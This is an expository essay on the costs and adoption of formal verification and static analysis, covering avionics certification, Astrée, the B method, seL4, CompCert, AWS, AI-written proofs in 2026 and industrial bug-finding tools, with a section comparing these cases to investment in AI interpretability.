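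Projects that follow DO-178 can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). The 1992 version, DO-178B, treated formal methods as an alternative that a company had to justify to the authorities. Its 2011 successor, DO-178C, came with a supplement, DO-333, which explains how proof can replace some of the tests. The FAA recognised the supplement in *AC 20-115C* (2013).

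A technique earns certification credit when the authorities accept its results as evidence that the software meets one of the objectives. The developer can then drop the work that used to provide that evidence. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009), call certification credit an important criterion for deciding how to introduce a formal technique. Up to then, Airbus had introduced only formal techniques that earned it.

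One of them was unit proof, which Airbus has used since 2002 in place of some tests of individual functions. An engineer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For a function that picks the higher of two sensor readings, the contract would state that the result equals one of the readings and is no lower than either. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that it fulfils the contract for every permitted input. If the tool can't complete the proof, an engineer helps it do so or finds out why the proof fails. Airbus used unit proof on parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

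The company can't simply stop testing. Tests also reveal gaps in the requirements and code that serves no purpose, so DO-333 asks for other ways of finding them:

- The developer must prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs.
- The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the conditions for every output.
- Data must flow through the program only as the design intends.
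- Reviewers must check that no code is present without a requirement for it.

The proofs cover the source code, but the aircraft runs a compiled version, so the developer has to show that compilation preserved the proved properties. The developer must also qualify the proof tool by running it on representative cases, and always has to run some tests on the real hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that, even with this extra work, unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier.

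In an experiment at Dassault Aviation, which makes business jets, engineers used proof to check that abnormal inputs could not break the assumptions built into flight-control software. Setting up the analysis took about one person-month. The manual analysis it replaced took about as long, but the engineers had to repeat it for every release. Proof therefore saved nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. In the terms used earlier, F was about equal to the saving from a single use.

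Airbus found it harder to save money across whole projects. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing the company's avionics software, and rising. More than a decade after the first unit proofs, formal techniques had improved efficiency only to a limited extent, partly because engineers still wrote designs informally and then had to prepare the input for the proof tools. Airbus therefore began writing the designs in formal languages, aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues expected to save 50% on the first two projects, both medium-sized, but did not yet have firm measurements. About 90% of the code was suitable for unit proof, and about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had described what stays true each time a loop repeats.

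Airbus had persuaded the authorities to accept unit proof before DO-333 existed, so regulators did not start this process. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) says the likely reasons for setting up a group on formal methods in 2005 include Airbus's experience, growing discomfort with the limits of testing, and the success of formal methods in other industries. Other companies still faced obstacles under the new rule. NASA's *DO-333 case studies* explains that the agency expected developers to need further guidance, and in 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce some.

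### Astrée and the errors no program should make

Airbus also used Astrée, an analyser developed at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Astrée is designed to prove that certain errors can never occur while a C program runs, such as dividing by zero or reading beyond the end of a table. For each variable, it calculates a range wide enough to include every value the variable could take. If a divisor's range is 1 to 45, division by zero is impossible, but if the range is 0 to 45, Astrée raises an alarm, even if the divisor is never actually zero.

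In November 2003, Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no errors of this kind. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (Delmas and Souyris, 2007) describes a harder case, in which a program of about 200,000 lines took six hours to analyse. The first run produced 467 alarms. Astrée's developers added a setting that gave more precise ranges, which cut the alarms to 327. Airbus then set the tool to consider each position in certain tables separately, which left 11. One of these was a genuine risk of dividing by zero. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

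This precision came from tailoring the tool to one family of programs, so the supplier might have to adapt it again if the software changed. Delmas and Souyris conclude that such a tool needs a one-to-one relationship between supplier and customer. Airbus had good reason to accept that cost because its flight-control software was growing quickly, from 130,000 lines in the first version for the A340 to a million for the A380, according to Cousot (2007), one of Astrée's creators. This kind of analysis added assurance and saved manual checking, but Moy and Ledinot note that, unlike unit proof, it was not an alternative to testing.

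### A metro line without drivers

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with no drivers to stop a train if its control software failed. The developers used the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the software and its safety properties, then refine it step by step until a tool can translate it into code. Each refinement produces proof obligations, statements that somebody must prove to show the more detailed version still has the required properties.

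The safety-critical software came to 86,000 lines of Ada, with 27,800 proof obligations. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014), a mailing-list post, reports that 8.1% of the obligations needed human help, which took 7.1 person-months. For a shuttle at Roissy airport, completed in 2006, engineers needed only 4.6 person-months of manual proof for 158,000 lines, about two-thirds less per line. Specifications took more work than proofs. On the Canarsie line in New York, formalising the requirements took 28 person-months, compared with nine for the manual proofs and nine for functional tests.

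Results on line 14 appear to have been very good, although the most enthusiastic accounts come from interested parties. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, the operator, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, claims that the system has remained reliable for more than 25 years. The industry also paid for the method again, which is stronger evidence. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* reports that Siemens has used the method since 1998 and went on to build many other train control systems, including one in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that carries 115,000 passengers a day.

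### How AI models compare

An AI model is far easier to correct than a chip, as OpenAI's quick return to the older GPT-4o showed. But proof can pay even for a product that can be patched, if late corrections are expensive, whether because chips must be replaced or because verification must be repeated. Dassault saved money because it kept releasing new versions, each of which needed another round of checks. For an AI lab, late corrections are most clearly a problem when it publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies, or when a model does irreversible damage before anyone notices.

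The maker also has to bear the loss itself. Intel's loss was large, public and easy to measure, and it appeared in the company's accounts within a quarter. Much of the harm from a misbehaving chatbot falls on its users rather than the lab. AMD's proofs suggest that a disaster at one lab could influence the others, but it would probably have to cost that lab a lot of money.

The biggest difference between AI models and the earlier cases is that AI models have no precise specification. Even Intel, which had written descriptions of its instructions, missed three errors because its formal versions were wrong. Astrée's approach may partly avoid this problem, because it didn't need a full account of how an aircraft should fly, only a list of errors that no program should make. A lab could similarly focus on a few behaviours that are easy to recognise, such as helping to write malicious code. It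 would still have to define them largely through examples, and it would get a measured error rate instead of a proof.

AI labs would also find it harder to reuse their work. Successive Intel processors run the same instructions, so a specification written for one remains mostly valid for the next. Sparse autoencoders carry over poorly between generations of models. The labelled conversations used to train a probe are closer to Intel's specifications, because they describe a model's behaviour rather than its internals.

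Intel invested in proof without certification credit, so credit was not essential. It mattered at Airbus because the company already had to pay for extensive testing, and credit reduced how much it had to buy. No established rule like DO-333 lets an AI lab skip a required test by examining a model's internals. Such a rule would achieve little unless the required tests were expensive. Airbus was trying to reduce its largest software development cost, whereas an AI lab's usual remedy, fine-tuning, is already cheap.

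## Proving software correct, from seL4 to proofs written by AI

Intel and Airbus proved parts of their products correct because errors or mandatory tests were costing them a lot of money. Most software companies have neither problem, and few have ever paid for a proof. AI systems have recently made proofs far cheaper to write, so we can now see how much of that reluctance was due to price.

### What proof cost when experts wrote it

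seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. A mistake there can defeat every other protection on the machine. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, mostly at NICTA, an Australian research centre with government funding, proved that its C code does only what its specification allows. They described the work in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009).

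The team used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The team's specification, about 4,900 lines long, described what each kernel operation does but not how. A second, more detailed description added the data structures and algorithms. The team proved that the detailed version did only what the specification allowed, and then that the C code did only what the detailed version allowed. They had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly.

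The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Each person-year of proof work covered about 435 lines of code. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an AI engineer, that would be about $1,150 a line. Academic researchers cost much less, and the seL4 team has since put the cost at roughly $400 a line. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work exposed another 144.

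A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can put errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French public research institute, built a C compiler called CompCert and proved that the programs it produces behave as their source code prescribes. Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Compilers are unusually well suited to proof because the source program already defines what the output should do.

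Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They ran randomly generated C programs through the compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every mainstream compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They found some errors in the unproved parts of CompCert, but in six CPU-years of testing they found no wrong code from the parts that Leroy's team had proved correct.

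Both projects were technical successes, but neither shows that a company would have paid for them, because public research money covered most of the work. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an essay from Galois, a US firm that does this kind of work for clients, argues that both proved verified software of industrial quality was possible without showing that it was the best use of a client's money.

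### Amazon began with designs

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, started with a method that took much less work. Its engineers wrote models of their designs in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and permitted steps. Suppose two servers share a lock, and each can request it, receive it, crash or restart. An engineer writes down these steps and the rule that the two servers must never hold the lock at the same time. A program called a model checker then tries every possible order of steps and prints any that breaks the rule.

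*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), by Chris Newcombe, Tim Rath and colleagues, reports that engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems and that newcomers to the language got useful results within two to three weeks. An 804-line model of part of the S3 storage service exposed two bugs. A 939-line model of the DynamoDB database exposed three, one of which appeared only after a sequence of at least 35 steps. That bug had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing.

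Newcombe and colleagues presented the method to other engineers as "debugging designs" and avoided talking about proof. The description was accurate, since a model checker covers only a small version of the system (three servers, say, instead of thousands) and nothing guarantees that the code follows the design. But a team could spend a few weeks, find a serious bug, and then decide whether to continue.

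Amazon later automated proof for one narrow question shared by millions of customers, which is whether an access policy makes their data public. These policies state who may do what with a customer's data, and a careless one can expose private files to the whole internet. John Backes, Pauline Bolignano and colleagues described Amazon's tool, Zelkova, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). It turns a policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver looks for any request from a stranger that the policy would allow, and if none exists, the data is not public.

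By 2022 AWS was running a billion of these queries a day, according to Neha Rungta's *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. Customers don't need to write a specification or know any logic, because Amazon defined "public" once and uses that definition for all of them. This spreads the upfront cost over far more uses than seL4 could, much as an activation probe pays for itself on a busy service.

AWS eventually paid for a full proof too. Aleks Chakarov and colleagues' *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2024) describes four years of work to replace the engine that decides whether to allow each request, a decision AWS makes a billion times a second. The team proved the new code correct and checked that it behaved like the old engine. Besides reducing errors, the proof benefited AWS commercially. Engineers could optimise the code without fearing that they would change its decisions, which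 made it three times faster for customers.

### Why most buyers refuse

Few companies have Amazon's scale. The Galois researcher who wrote about selling formal methods recalls that most sales calls ended without a project, usually because nobody could find one that would help the client.

A common difficulty was that proof projects deliver most of their benefit at the end. Engineers typically write definitions and prove minor results before they prove the main theorem. Clients would ask what they could get for a certain sum in a certain number of months, and the answer was often a set of definitions. Most clients didn't call back after the researcher proposed four times as much time and eight times as much money. Testing is useful sooner, since a few tests will usually find a few bugs.

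Many clients also saw little value in fewer bugs. They already expected errors, or had designed their systems to keep working despite them. One maker of high-assurance systems told someone at Galois that reliability didn't win or lose it any sales. The company did care about compliance testing, because its engineers were writing millions of tests by hand and it couldn't sell the product without them. Airbus had the same motive when it used proof to replace mandatory tests.

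Even a willing client could have trouble understanding what it was buying. For AWS LibCrypto, an encryption library, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what its proofs covered. The essay describes how such caveats disappear as results pass from the engineers to the chief technology officer to the press office, which announces that the system has no bugs. Small changes in what a client wants can also change the price drastically. One version of the LibCrypto theorems covered a few fixed key sizes and another covered any size. The two looked almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first.

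Finally, most clients still had cheaper ways to improve their software. A company without a proper set of tests should write some before it buys a proof. Experts had audited the LibCrypto code for years before Galois verified it, and few organisations have components that deserve so much attention. The essay therefore concludes that engineers who avoid formal methods are mostly making a reasonable judgement about costs and benefits, rather than acting out of ignorance or conservatism. A firm that sells formal methods has no reason to exaggerate how hard they are to sell, and it hears mainly from companies that were already interested.

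### Keeping a proof up to date

Practitioners have similar doubts. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people with experience of proving that code meets its specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-two said the deciding factor was how critical the software is. Nineteen said the work takes a lot of expertise, and ten cited costs and benefits as a barrier to wider use. One called verification "ridiculously expensive". The counts include only people who raised a subject in open conversation, so they don't measure how many would have agreed if asked. But 17 of the 30 had helped to develop the tools they used, so they probably leaned towards optimism.

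Twelve interviewees raised proof maintenance, which Brugger and colleagues consider a major barrier that research has neglected. When programmers change verified code, someone has to update the specification and proof to match. Eight complained that proofs can break for no good reason. A small change to one definition may cause an automated prover to fail on something unrelated, because the prover searches by trial and error and the change redirects the search. The project behind Lean, a popular proof assistant, describes this problem in its own history (Lean, 2026). Its founder, Leonardo de Moura, had earlier created a solver called Z3, which caught thousands of defects at Microsoft but was too brittle for proofs about whole programs, because minor edits to the code could break them.

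Proofs have to be maintained when the code changes, so their cost is never entirely fixed. Several interviewees recommended verification mainly for stable, self-contained code such as libraries. AI models don't fit that description, because a lab has to rebuild much of its tooling for each new generation.

Eight of the 29 hoped that AI would help with proofs and specifications, as it has now begun to do, and one thought it could "change the cost-benefit landscape".

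### What AI proved in 2026

Until recently, even small proofs took weeks. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that, in a model of a payment system, anyone whose transaction the system accepts will be able to pay the fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

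Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for it to crash. For each library, programmers had already written short test programs that pass the random data to a function. For example, a test program for an image-reading library might pass random bytes to its decoder.

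Claude turned these tests into theorems that cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these starting points. They show that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct.

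Reports differ on how much proof Claude wrote. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), both give 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion. The lower figure fits the other known numbers better. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, and 239 programs of that size would need about 143 million lines.

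At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, people would have needed 18,000 person-years to write 180 million lines. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because machine-written proofs can be wordy and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than full correctness. Still, the cost must have fallen enormously. If a line averages 15 tokens and a million generated tokens cost $25, the finished text alone would cost about $68,000, or less than $300 for each of the 239 starting points. The real cost was certainly higher, since an AI agent rereads its work and throws away failed attempts. But even if it was a hundred times higher, each proof would have cost about as much as three weeks of an engineer's time at $500,000 a year.

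OpenNET reports that along the way Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. In libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, it found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. In a few cases Claude also checked for more than crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows the published standard, and it wrote an interpreter for part of Python with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The interpreter matched the standard version of Python on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known special cases.

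The guarantees don't cover errors that arise when several threads of a program run at once, when a program loads shared code while running, or when hardware misbehaves. A proof that a function never crashes also doesn't show that it returns the right answer.

Other groups soon published comparable work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the much more complicated family of processors found in most PCs and servers. Experts guided the AI models that helped produce it. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that a team of AI agents from Google DeepMind had proved central security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote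 about 6.5 million lines of proof.

### Cheaper proofs and the demand for them

If price was the main obstacle, cheaper proofs should bring in more buyers. Interest has grown. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) points to a sharp rise in searches for the subject over two years, and investors have followed. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth, founded in early 2026, raised this sum in its first funding round.

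The evidence is less clear than it looks, because the need for proof rose as its cost fell. Anthropic introduced its results by warning that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so ordinary defences no longer suffice. Gavran adds that programmers don't fully understand the code that AI agents write for them, and need other ways to trust it. Galois's essay had argued that a formal method becomes worthwhile when it gets cheaper or when its benefits grow. Since 2025 both have happened, so nobody can say how much the fall in cost would have achieved alone.

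The other complication is that the money comes largely from people who want to show what is possible, as it did for seL4 and CompCert. AI companies and Theorem did the work on the 123 libraries and on Signal, and investors are funding the start-ups. A stronger sign of demand would be ordinary software companies buying proofs for their own products year after year, as Siemens kept using the B method for trains.

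AI has also made the alternatives to proof cheaper. Some bugs never cause a crash but break an unwritten rule about what the program should do, for example by letting one customer see another's order. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A manager who wants the cheapest adequate method may still have good reason not to choose proof.

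### The specification becomes the bottleneck

The crash proofs were cheap partly because nobody had to work out what to prove. Programmers had already written the fuzz tests, and nearly everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash, but most of what people want from it is harder to state.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has therefore moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the real program or that the theorem expresses what the programmer wanted. For example, before proving anything about a queue that several parts of a program share, an engineer must decide what can fail and whether the important property is that items leave in the order they arrived, that no part of the program can block the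 others, or that memory stays intact.

AI can get both the model and the theorem wrong. When researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that uses a well-known algorithm called Raft, it produced one very close to the model in the original Raft paper. The result passed every automatic check but had little in common with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, specifications from leading AI models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

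Translating a mathematical statement into formal language can change its meaning. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3² is 9. Researchers gave an AI system a version of this statement with the wrong answer, 51, and asked it to translate it into formal language. Its translation specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another experiment that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements passed the software's checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

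Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expert help with specifications, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But people who used AI for their own proofs describe the same experience. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work on a cryptography proof went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full protocol, reviewing them can mean checking a thousand lines. The review was still much easier than checking the original paper's arguments by hand.

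In the Signal project, which is larger, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. The software accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification, and a person guides the agent that writes the specification. No one needs to read the proofs, but people do need to check the specifications and definitions, because any mistake in them could make the proofs worthless.

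Keles doubts that specifications can cover some kinds of software. A car seat or a user interface has to suit the people who use it, and no formula captures that. Keles is more optimistic about proof for software like a database, which, like an engine, has a simple job that engineers can define precisely. Keles also wants people to stop calling any program "formally verified" and instead name the properties somebody has proved, along with everything the proof assumes.

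There is some evidence on the other side. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a benchmark of short programming exercises that each come with a description of what the program should do. The results suggest that AI is good at formalising a clear request. In most real projects, though, the request is unclear, and one interviewee told Brugger and colleagues that the bottleneck was getting the intention out of a person's head.

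### What cheaper AI labour would do for interpretability

AI agents could lower the cost of interpretability in the same way. Language models already label features, and agents could write the software that records activations, run experiments and propose explanations. But a lower upfront cost may not be enough to end labs' hesitation, because the break-even point, n* = F / (c_f − c_i + b), also depends on the terms in the denominator.

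AI makes fine-tuning cheaper too. In the earlier example, the upfront cost F was $3 million, and each correction cost $50,000 with fine-tuning and $20,000 with the new tools. Suppose AI cuts all three costs to a tenth. If both methods work equally well, each correction now saves only $3,000, so the lab still needs 100 corrections to recover the $300,000 upfront cost. If each interpretability-based correction also prevents a $30,000 loss, AI lowers the break-even point from 50 corrections to about nine, because cheaper labour doesn't reduce the loss.

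Suppose $1 million of the $3 million pays people to specify what the tools should look for and to check the answers, and AI can't reduce that part. F then falls only to $1.2 million.

| Corrections needed to break even on one model | No extra loss avoided (b = $0) | Extra loss avoided (b = $30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 100 | 50 |
| AI cuts every cost to a tenth | 100 | 9 |
| The same, but $1 million of F stays | 400 | 36 |

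If b is zero, progress in AI can make interpretability a worse investment, because the cost of fine-tuning falls faster than the cost of the tools. This scenario is somewhat too harsh on interpretability, since people must also decide what to reward in fine-tuning, and that part of c_f may be hard to automate too. But the table shows why a lab shouldn't count on cheap AI labour to make interpretability a good investment. The case for interpretability would depend even more on whether it can prevent losses that fine-tuning can't.

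Proof also has an advantage over interpretability because a small, trusted program checks every step. Anthropic and Google could therefore let AI agents write millions of lines that nobody read. Interpretability has no such program. If an agent reports that a feature represents flattery, researchers can test that label on new text, or change the feature and see how the model's replies change. These tests can show that an explanation is wrong, but not that it is complete, so the lab has to spend more on checking or accept more mistakes.

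Somebody also has to specify what a model's internals should look like. Researchers don't yet know which features an honest reply should use, so they have no rule for activations equivalent to the rule that a program must not crash. When a lab trains a probe, labelled examples can stand in for a specification, much as the fuzz tests did for Claude, but a probe trained to detect flattery won't detect faults that nobody has thought of.

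A lab can compare a model's internals before and after an update, as Amazon could check its new authorization engine against the old one. But Amazon wanted both engines to make the same decisions, and a lab updates a model to change it, so somebody would still have to judge which differences were faults.

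## Static analysis: why some bug-finding tools were used and others ignored

Static analysers avoid much of the work of writing specifications, because most of them look for code that would be a mistake in almost any program. Many companies have bought or built one, but their programmers ignored its warnings. Their experience shows what can go wrong after someone pays the upfront cost.

### Why every analyser makes mistakes

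Programs often mark missing data with a null pointer, a variable that refers to nothing. A program that tries to read data through a null pointer usually crashes. In this example, find_account always returns a real account:

```
1  account = null
2  if id > 0: account = find_account(id)
3  write_to_log(id)
4  if id > 0:
5      print(account.name)
```

A simple analyser records what each variable could hold after each line. After line 1, account is null. Line 2 replaces it only if id is positive, so the analyser records that account may still be null. Line 5 reads the account's name, so the analyser raises an alarm. This is a false positive, because line 5 runs only when id is positive, and in that case line 2 has already found an account.

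Suppose a programmer changes line 4 to "if id >= 0". The program then crashes when id is zero, so the same alarm would be correct. This analyser treats the two versions the same because it doesn't record how account depends on id. Its designer can make it report both versions, which gives a false alarm on the first, or neither, which misses the error in the second.

A more careful analyser could follow every path through the program separately, but each "if" can double the number of paths, so 30 in a row can produce more than a billion. Extra computing power can't fully solve the problem, because Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly answer questions of this kind about all programs. An analyser that always gives an answer must therefore miss some errors or raise some false alarms. Astrée never misses an error of the kinds it checks for, so Airbus had to deal with its false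 alarms.

### What Coverity learned from its customers

Coverity, which was founded by academics and began selling its analyser in 2002, made the opposite choice. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reports that the tool skipped code that was hard to analyse, and that the company usually chose to raise fewer false alarms rather than find more bugs when it couldn't do both.

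Coverity aimed to keep false positives below 20% of the alarms from its established checks. Above 30%, customers easily lost confidence. They began to dismiss real but complicated bugs as false alarms, which made them trust the tool even less. The first few reports mattered most, and about three false ones at the start could convince people that the tool was useless.

Programmers also tended to call a report false when they didn't understand it. For many years, Coverity didn't report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. It could find them fairly easily but couldn't explain them to enough users. It came to prefer errors that took little analysis to find, since users had to retrace each step of the analysis to check the result.

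Some customers understood the bugs and didn't care. When Coverity's staff pointed out a serious memory error, developers sometimes shrugged and said that the program would crash and they would get a call. The easiest sale was to a group that had suffered badly from a bug the week before and then saw the tool find that bug.

Managers wanted the number of bugs to fall over time. One company fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors the tool had found, then installed a newer version, which found 3,600. The manager was furious. Coverity therefore tried to keep changes in the results below 5% from one version to the next, even though this ruled out some useful kinds of analysis.

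Coverity also had to keep paying for work that customers never saw. Different compilers accept different versions of the C language, and an analyser has to parse code before it can check it. The company kept a full-time team of some of its best engineers working solely on this. It could afford to because it had so many customers, more than 1,100 by mid-2011, with over 100,000 users (Coverity, 2011).

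Developers themselves gave similar reasons for avoiding static analysis. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, including 16 professionals at one large company. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but 19 had trouble understanding the results, 17 complained about customising the tools, 15 about how they fitted into their work, and 14 about the output, including false positives and long lists of warnings. The most common difficulty was missing or poor automatic fixes. One developer said of an analyser, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it". Everyone in the sample had used such tools, so the interviews can't show why other developers never try them.

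### Google's three failures and later success

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, an open-source analyser for Java.

In 2006 Google began running FindBugs every night on its entire codebase and putting the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard, which was outside their normal work.

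The team then sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings during a week set aside for the task. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those they reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to act on.

For the third attempt, the team put warnings into code review, where an engineer reads a colleague's change before it joins the main codebase. Later experience showed that this was the right place for them, but the attempt failed. False alarms made engineers lose confidence in the warnings, and because each engineer could filter them, people working on the same code saw different results. Google abandoned the system when it replaced its code-review tool in 2011.

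It had more success with simple checks built into the compiler. The team searched the whole codebase for a particular mistake and proposed corrections. Once engineers had approved them, the team made the compiler reject any new case. These checks had to produce no false positives, because a false alarm would stop someone's work. In a survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged by the compiler to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase.

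For less certain warnings, Google built Tricorder, a platform that runs many analysers and displays their results in code review. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action, even when the warning is correct. Each analyser must keep these below 10%, a limit that began as a fairly arbitrary choice. Reviewers can click "Please fix", and anyone who dislikes a warning can click "Not useful". If an analyser gets too many "Not useful" clicks, the Tricorder team switches it off until its author improves it. About once a week, an engineer complained that one particular check was mistaken. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped after the team reworded its message.

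By January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 code changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times. Engineers outside the Tricorder team had contributed 125 of its 146 analysers, often after struggling with a bug in their own code. The central team therefore had to provide the platform but didn't have to think of every check.

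Google still refused to pay for more sophisticated analysis that follows data through many functions. Sadowski and colleagues called the upfront cost of the infrastructure "prohibitive", and it was expensive even to find out whether complicated checks would be worthwhile. Google also had plenty of simple checks left to add.

### The same warnings at a better moment

Facebook did pay for the deeper analysis when it bought Monoidics, a start-up whose research became Infer, in 2013. Infer summarises what each function in a program needs beforehand and what it may return. It uses this summary wherever other code calls the function, so it doesn't have to re-analyse everything after each change. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found a possible null pointer by following 61 steps through several functions. In some categories, including null pointers, more than half of the bugs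 that Facebook's developers fixed involved several functions, so simpler checks would have missed them.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company first ran Infer overnight on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of its reports were false, but developers acted on almost none of them.

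Facebook then had Infer examine each change during code review and comment only on new problems. The analysis and the false-positive rate did not change, but developers now fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. When Facebook open-sourced Infer in 2015, it put the recent fix rate at about 80%.

Developers explained that an overnight report made them stop their current work and remember different code, which they might not have written. During code review they were already thinking about the change. The comparison wasn't controlled. The overnight trial was small and covered old code, while the later reports covered code that developers had just written, so we can't separate the effect of timing from that of relevance. But the large improvement didn't require a more accurate analyser.

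Facebook tolerated more false alarms when a missed bug could be serious. Zoncolan, its analyser for security and privacy faults, sent uncertain warnings to security engineers, whose job included sorting through them. Only about a third of its warning categories were reliable enough to use on code changes under review. Over six months, Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or rewards for outside bug reports.

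### Microsoft's rules for device drivers

A driver is software that lets an operating system use a device such as a network card. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that faulty drivers caused 85% of crashes in Windows XP. Hardware companies write many of these drivers, but customers may blame Windows when it crashes, so Microsoft had reason to pay for an analyser that others could use.

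Its Static Driver Verifier checks whether a driver follows the rules for interacting with Windows, such as not releasing a lock it hasn't acquired. The verifier's engine, SLAM, makes a simplified copy of the driver with the same branches but almost none of its data, then searches for a path that breaks a rule. When it finds one, it checks whether the real driver could follow it. If not, SLAM adds to the copy the fact that makes the path impossible and searches again. In the five-line example, adding whether id is positive would remove the false alarm.

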